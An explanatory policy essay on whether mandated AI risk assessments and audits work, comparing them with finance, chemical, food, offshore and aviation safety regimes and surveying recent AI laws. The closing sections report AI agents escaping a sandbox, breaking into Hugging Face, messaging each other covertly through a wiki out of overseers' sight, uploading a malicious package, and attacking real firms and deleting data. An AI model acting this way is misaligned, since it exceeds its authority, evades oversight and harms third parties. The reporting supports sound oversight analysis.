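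Gyges answers the title question with "No". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that supervisors can call on the power of the state, whereas METR has only the authority that Anthropic grants it and can withdraw. METR also had about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work because of its staff's social ties.

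METR's financial ties are harder to judge. Gyges points out that free tokens are valuable because they are the main product AI companies sell. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. METR compares favourably with accounting firms on direct payments, because those firms live on fees from the companies they audit, but unfavourably on friendships.

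METR's record weakens the charge that it can't be critical of Anthropic. It has publicly called the company's evidence inadequate, and one of its employees found weaknesses in the company's monitoring. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have done less. The objection that METR lacks authority still stands, however, because Anthropic can release a model despite a critical review.

The best reply comes from Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, who proposes publishing far more of the evidence about risk. Cotra thinks this should come before any talk of "verifying" or "auditing" what companies claim. It would also open the evaluators to scrutiny. Other scientists would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. They could see which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. If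 this worked, METR's own friendships would matter less because other scientists could check its conclusions against the evidence.

That reply only partly holds for the November assessment. Readers learned that important evidence was missing and roughly what it concerned, but they couldn't examine it, so they had to rely on METR's judgement on those points. Companies may have good reasons for such redactions, since details of how to speed up AI research would help their rivals. But an evaluator's independence matters most for the evidence it can't publish, so METR's ties are a bigger problem for its work with deep access than for its public research.

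### The comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest as AI auditors, because the companies they examine pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, and its accounts proved to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a listed company's independent directors to hire the auditor, instead of the managers whose figures the auditor checks. The act also bans auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and requires a new lead partner every five years.

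| | Accounts of a US listed company | Illinois frontier audit | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who hires and pays?** | Independent directors hire the auditor, and the company pays | The developer does both | Anthropic grants access; donors pay, and AI companies provide free tokens |
| **Who is liable for a bad audit?** | The audit firm, to investors and regulators | The act's fines apply to the developer; claims against auditors are untested | Nobody under any AI audit law |
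| **Who inspects the auditor?** | A public oversight board | The act gives nobody this task | Other researchers, as far as METR can publish its evidence |
| **What is the criterion?** | Accounting rules written by an outside body | The act and the developer's own framework | METR's scientific judgement |

Liability gives accountants a reason to be thorough. If a share prospectus contains materially false accounts, investors can sue the firm that certified them, and the firm must show that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. A patient hurt in an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would have a much harder case against the developer's auditor, because the patient never relied on the audit report and the auditor may have been right that the developer followed its own framework.

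Inspection matters because a client can't easily tell a thorough audit from a careless one, and may prefer the careless one. From the late 1970s, American firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another's work under a programme run by their professional body. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of finished audits. In about 46 percent of those it inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession. Even so, a lot of poor work can survive in an old profession with detailed rules and the threat of lawsuits. Nobody will be checking for poor work when the first Illinois reports arrive.

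Stronger rules on hiring, liability and inspection would not change the standard that auditors apply to AI developers. An Illinois auditor compares a frontier developer's conduct mainly with promises that the developer wrote. If the developer's framework includes a one-hour test, an honest and well-inspected auditor will check that the test lasted an hour, even if an hour is too short. In financial auditing, a company can't choose its own definition of profit, so an accountant can fault its accounts even when they follow the company's own policy exactly.

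## Did compulsory risk assessment make older industries safer?

Auditing a risk assessment is worth the cost only if the assessment makes the product safer. The AI laws are too new for us to know whether it does, but governments have required similar assessments from chemical plants, juice makers, oil companies and aircraft manufacturers for decades. The results range from a measurable fall in pollution to an aircraft that caught fire in flight about eighteen months after contractors and officials finished its safety document.

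### Toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, fourteen US states passed laws that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, one of the fourteen, doesn't require firms to carry out their plans. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare states that had such laws with states that didn't.

Suppose the average plant in the planning states cut its yearly releases from 200,000 pounds to 120,000, while similar plants elsewhere cut theirs from 200,000 to 180,000. Releases fell by 20,000 pounds even without the laws, so economists would attribute only the additional 60,000-pound reduction to them. They call this method *difference-in-differences*.

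Those figures are invented, but the real gap was about as large. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants under the planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. Bennear also found that these plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The benefit seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because firms had found most of the cheap improvements by then.

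This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, even where the law doesn't force them to act on the plan. The evidence has weaknesses, though. The states chose to pass these laws, and a state worried about toxic chemicals may also inspect its factories more often. Measuring releases in total pounds gives a mild solvent the same weight as a potent carcinogen. The plants also reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

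Other studies found smaller or less certain effects. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* follows nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and puts the fall in releases at 11 to 15 percent, but it covers a broader set of pollution prevention programmes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal scheme for metal finishers that seemed to work because the firms that joined had cut their pollution since 1992. A researcher found that much of the improvement came before the scheme began in 1998. Coglianese and Nash conclude that strategies of this kind can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main way to protect the environment. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese describe the gains from flexible rules as "marginal and at times only potential".

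Bennear's study would be hard to repeat for frontier AI. The leading developers are few and sell almost everywhere, so a law in California or Brussels leaves no similar group of unregulated companies for comparison. There is also no public inventory of AI harms like the one for toxic releases. Admissions software is a more promising subject. If every provider had to re-check a sample of rejected applications and report the error rate each year, a researcher could at least see whether the rate fell after the duties began.

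### Fruit juice

Officials can also count illnesses from contaminated food, although they miss many. After a series of outbreaks, including one in 1996 that investigators linked to apple juice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the planning system already used in meat plants, to juice. The agency announced the rule in January 2001 (FDA, 2001), and it took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business.

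*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice. The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences analysis of federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008.

That range looks more precise than the underlying data allow. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* counts only 21 outbreaks in eleven years, so one large outbreak can greatly change the annual total. Still, the result measures how many people got sick, which matters more to the public than how many plants had a plan.

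The rule required processors to meet a numerical target as well as have a plan. Government advisers had recommended combining HACCP with a "5-log reduction", according to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, and the agency adopted that target. It means that treatment must reduce the most dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice by a factor of 100,000. Minor and Parrett's estimate therefore covers the plan and the target together, and doesn't show how well the plan would have worked alone.

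Juice makers could meet the target because they already had pasteurisation, which kills bacteria reliably and can be tested in a laboratory. Developers of frontier models have no comparable safeguard. In the earlier hospital example, hired testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 200 tries. Even if every try would have succeeded without the safeguards, that is a reduction by a factor of about 67, or less than 2 logs. A model's filters also have to stop hackers who study them for weak points, a problem that pasteurisation doesn't have.

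### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a British platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the shared pipelines while the fire burned, and 167 people died. According to *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Britain had regulated offshore safety since the Sea Gem platform collapsed in 1965, killing 13 workers. But inspectors mostly checked equipment against detailed rules. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, found that they had looked only superficially at how the company managed safety.

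Cullen recommended that every installation have a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operator can control its major hazards. The regulations that followed took effect in 1993. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes how they work. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, shows how it will control each danger, and argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It must consult the workers' safety representatives. Engineers at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, then question the argument and ask for better evidence. The installation can operate only with an accepted safety case, which the operator must review at least every five years.

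Like the AI laws, the British regulations don't specify an acceptable level of risk. They rely instead on experts who can tell when an operator's reasoning is poor. HSE reviews about 100 safety cases a year and charges the operators for its time. In 2015 it carried out 135 planned inspections and 92 investigations and found more than 750 breaches, although all the installations were supposed to have accepted safety cases. It issued 35 enforcement notices and got the other problems fixed less formally. The system also keeps some detailed rules. For example, official guidance calls for enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150 percent of the people on board, unless the operator can justify a different number.

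It is hard to show how much safer this has made the industry. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1993. But even without safety cases, if such a disaster happened once every 25 years on average, there would be about a one in four chance of going 33 years without one.

Small accidents provide more data. Suppose platforms have 20 serious gas leaks a year and one leak in 500 leads to a disaster, which again means one disaster every 25 years. If a new rule halves the number of leaks, inspectors will count about 50 over the next five years instead of 100, and can be fairly sure something has improved. They would need to wait a century or more to see the same improvement in the number of disasters.

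Norway has a similar system, and its regulator combines gas leaks, fires, problems with well control and other incidents into a single indicator, weighted by how likely each is to lead to a major accident. The National Academies report that the indicator implied a fall in risk of about 50 percent over roughly the decade before 2018. That is encouraging, but the regulator designed the indicator itself, and there is no comparison group. Norway had also adopted the system long before that decade, so the fall may be due as much to better equipment as to the rules. British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions all told the National Academies that their systems had reduced the risk of major accidents, but admitted that they couldn't easily measure by how much.

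Other countries have nevertheless moved in the same direction. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes how the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 led to calls for the United States to adopt a system closer to the British one. *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear, 2015) found that American, British and Norwegian regulation was converging on a mix of planning duties, detailed rules and strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if it wasn't careless.

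Frontier AI resembles the offshore industry in having few companies to supervise. HSE's planned inspections in 2015 involved 47 operators, and 21 companies had signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice by September 2026. A regulator with enough specialists could get to know every developer well. The main difference is that the European AI Office receives a developer's safety argument, but the developer can put the model on sale without the Office accepting it.

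### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on a 1950s airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when leaking fuel touched a duct carrying very hot air, in a lower-fuselage bay with no system for putting out fires.

The aircraft had a safety case, as military rules required. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The job took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

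Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to his summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the fatal hazard, fire from the hot duct, was on the list as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team then rated it "Tolerable" without adequate grounds. The people responsible had therefore identified the danger, but nobody had assessed it properly.

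Several people could have caught the mistake. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately didn't tell the ministry how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and didn't read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base, who knew most about how the aircraft leaked and aged, had no part in the work, and few had heard of the safety case.

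Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it was partly out of date because the manufacturer did not fit permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment until about 1989, and the air force began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

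Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". An audit that examined only the process might have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard list, an independent adviser and a signature, without testing whether its safety case was sound.

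Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if used properly. He recommended keeping them short, writing them in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft safe.

Like BAE Systems, frontier developers assess products they built, but METR has read Anthropic's reports far more critically than QinetiQ read those of BAE Systems. The closer parallel is the belief that a product is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. That belief is even less reliable for AI models, which change much faster than aircraft. The admissions company could also repeat the mistake of leaving out the operators if it estimated the effect of human review without asking any admissions officers.

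### The Boeing 737 MAX

BAE Systems assessed an aircraft that was more than 30 years old, whereas Boeing assessed the 737 MAX while its engineers were still designing it. Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft still crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

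The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new aircraft, but American law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing judged that if its MCAS software activated by mistake in normal flight, the result would not be catastrophic, because the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so this less serious rating made it easier to justify software that relied on one sensor.

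Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had also not tested how pilots would react to the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time.

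Boeing also changed the software after the first assessment. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but in 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they did not. The FAA approved the aircraft without fully reviewing the more powerful version.

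The checks on most high-risk AI in the EU are weaker than those on Boeing. Boeing's employees were working on behalf of an agency that had to approve the aircraft, whereas the admissions company can certify its own program without outside approval. AI developers also change their products much more often than Boeing does. The EU Code requires them to reassess a model after a relevant change, but this helps only if the developer notices that one of its assumptions no longer holds. Anthropic, for example, made its February risk estimate while its biological filters were off for contractors.

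### The conditions for success

These cases are not a fair sample, because the Nimrod and the 737 MAX are famous for crashing and nobody has counted the safety cases that led an engineer to replace a dangerous part in time. The crashes show how an assessment can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often assessments fail.

The strongest evidence of success comes from toxic releases and juice, where the harm is frequent enough for outsiders to count. If a factory manager plans badly, both the manager and the state will see it in the next year's figures. Risk assessment could work in the same way for AI that makes many similar decisions about people, provided somebody checks a sample of those decisions. A biological attack or a loss of control over a model is much more like the Nimrod fire, because a poor assessment and a good one look the same until the disaster happens.

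Small accidents can partly make up for this, as they do offshore, if they have the same causes as large ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary workplace injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005, but preventing falls does little to prevent explosions. In AI, the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests are useful warnings because they involve the same behaviour that people fear on a larger scale. The number of rude answers a chatbot gives is a weaker guide to that danger, as the injury record was at Texas City.

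Competent people also have to examine the warnings and the assessment. HSE employs specialists in fields from well engineering to emergency planning. The National Academies note that Norway had to retrain its staff and hire many technical experts when it moved away from detailed rules. Both regulators struggled to keep such people when oil companies paid much more. AI regulators face the same problem, and their work is harder because developers disagree about how to measure the risks.

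Finally, the regulator must have the power to stop a dangerous product and be willing to use it. HSE can refuse a safety case, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a frontier model, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois give no agency that power. The FAA had that power throughout the 737 MAX affair. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

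## What happened where algorithms, platforms and frontier models had to be assessed?

Rules requiring companies to assess their algorithms are much newer than the offshore safety case, but some have been in force for several years. Researchers and officials have learned a good deal about how companies comply with these rules, less about the quality of the information companies provide, and almost nothing about whether harm has fallen. A published report shows only that a company met its duty to publish. Outsiders may learn nothing useful from it, and even a useful report may change nothing for the people at risk.

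### New York's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen applicants for jobs or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

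The audit centres on the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.75 has to publish the figure but can keep using the tool unless discrimination law prevents it.

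*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check on what employers had published. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. The study covered 391 employers and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

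The 18 audits represent 5 percent of the 391 employers, but the compliance rate is unknown because the law may not cover all of them. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways. Two employers can use the same software slightly differently, and only one will need an audit. If the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance, and if it covered 200, the rate would be 9 percent.

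Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published are probably more favorable than the ones they didn't. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

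An employer's lawyer might well recommend publishing nothing. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost much more. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this behaviour, because a firm has little reason to produce findings that are likely to cost it money.

The city could have weakened that incentive by checking compliance, but in a December 2025 audit the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the responsible city department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32.

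The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the test calls that auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Its staff also had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

*Null Compliance* reports one clear change in conduct. An employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs so that it would comply with the law. This may or may not have helped applicants, since human recruiters can also be biased and don't have to publish impact ratios. The study concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

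### Large platforms in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission names each service that must follow the strictest rules, so companies can't decide for themselves that they are exempt. These services are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Every year, their owners must assess "systemic" risks such as the sale of illegal goods, damage to elections and harm to children. They must also reduce these risks and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

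The companies first had to complete these assessments in 2023, but most of the reports became public only in late November 2024, along with the first audits. The reports typically rated each risk on the Act's list and described the measures already in place. Civil-society groups that studied the first round found much more about harmful material posted by users than about how the platforms' own design, such as their recommendation algorithms, might add to the harm. They also found too little data to judge whether the measures worked, and few signs that companies had consulted the people affected.

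A parent might therefore learn that a platform has a policy against content promoting self-harm, but not how many teenagers still see such content. The information is better than before the Act, when companies didn't have to publish an assessment, but it is hard to test.

The Commission has acted on missing and poor assessments. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. Companies must assess a feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, and the Commission suspected TikTok had not done so. It opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and in August it made a legally binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

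This is the clearest example in these regimes of an assessment duty changing a product. The Commission could rely on the missing assessment, so it didn't have to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted, and the case contains no measurement of the harm it prevented.

In July 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had done a poor risk assessment, relying on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission had collected its own evidence about the risk and compared it with Temu's account. Its test purchases showed that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to reply before the Commission decides.

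In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, not for anything related to risk assessment.

### Colorado's abandoned assessments

In May 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a much broader law than New York's. It covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers would also have had to complete an annual impact assessment. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

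Businesses objected to the cost of Colorado's AI law and to its broad definitions. Legislators couldn't agree on a revision in a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. President Trump added to the pressure in December 2025 by criticising the law in an executive order against state AI rules. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one. The new law drops the compulsory impact assessments and focuses on telling people when automated systems affect decisions about them and giving them a way to challenge the result.

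Nobody can say whether Colorado's assessments would have reduced discrimination, but the case is evidence about the politics of requiring them. Companies could calculate the cost in advance, while applicants did not know which of them might benefit.

### California's first year

SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic published one to meet this requirement in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

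According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI's framework commits it to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of the four standard risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which include loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving a tier for any of them.

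OpenAI had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the newer framework explains how its practices meet specific regulations.

The Midas Project, an outside group, could find this gap only because SB 53 had made OpenAI publish a promise, so the law did produce better information. The promise also had to be specific, because the group could not have checked a statement that OpenAI would merely "consider" loss of control.

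It is less certain that OpenAI broke the law, because the company may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. The dispute would then be about whether its public reports summarised its assessments properly. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026, and the maximum penalty for these would be $3 million. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed that claim too.

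The confidential part of the regime is harder to judge because outsiders can't easily check how many summaries of internal-use risks developers have sent, or how good they are. A large developer should have sent at least three by now under the default quarterly schedule in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, notes that the office will start publishing anonymised yearly information about safety incidents in 2027.

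The law faced its hardest test in July, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that AI agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get the answers to a test. About 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

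OpenAI apparently didn't have to report the hack to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois law would cover the incident. The definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, and a hack that exposes data may involve none of these.

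*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies and urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The system failed to ensure this in July, when the public learned about the hack from the companies involved and outside investigators.

OpenAI then asked for a stronger law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, pointed out that such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't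 easily afford to comply, but added that the rules might still be necessary.

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access, added monitoring and paused some internal work on Astra until stronger controls were in place. The company said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These changes were substantial, but they followed a public embarrassment, and nothing suggests that an assessment written for SB 53 prompted them.

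### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

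The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no published assessment had revealed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state therefore learned about most of them through an investigation that could demand answers, and Bonta complains that even then the company supplied few details. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

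Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misled customers instead. Bonta also wants the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models. If Bonta wins the case, such an order could do more for safety than a fine under SB 53.

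### The European Commission's requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's frontier rules on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act.

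The Commission has also received an incident report from OpenAI. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had used an abandoned German-language wiki for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks.

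The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the kind of harm, and nobody has shown that the agents harmed anyone, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

The Next Web identifies another gap. Article 55 applies only once a company has put a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. California's law does cover internal models, but if one breaks into another company's servers without hurting anybody, the incident may not have to be reported under either law.

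In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about changed assessments is a good one, because a company that rates a risk the same before and after its agents broke into somebody's servers should be able to explain why. But the answers go to the Commission, so the public can't yet judge them.

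So far the Commission has announced questions, but no fine or recall. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't use its stronger powers. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

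### Had the companies foreseen the break-ins?

The industry had imagined attacks of this kind. Hugging Face wrote that what happened to it "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. OpenAI had listed cyber offence and loss of control in its framework two months earlier. But listing a danger is only the first step in assessing it. The Nimrod's safety case also listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.6 that summer without publishing a tier for loss of control, so outsiders couldn't tell how serious it thought the danger was.

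Bonta argues in his complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. If Bonta can prove that, OpenAI had the knowledge it needed for a good assessment and didn't act on it.

Anthropic has published much more about its own four break-ins, which all happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions called the partner's environment a simulation, but it was connected to the real internet by mistake.

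In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter the database of a real security company. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

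In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. The company later tested that belief by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changing the evidence it saw. The model mostly carried on when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

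Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now blames its models' recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue.

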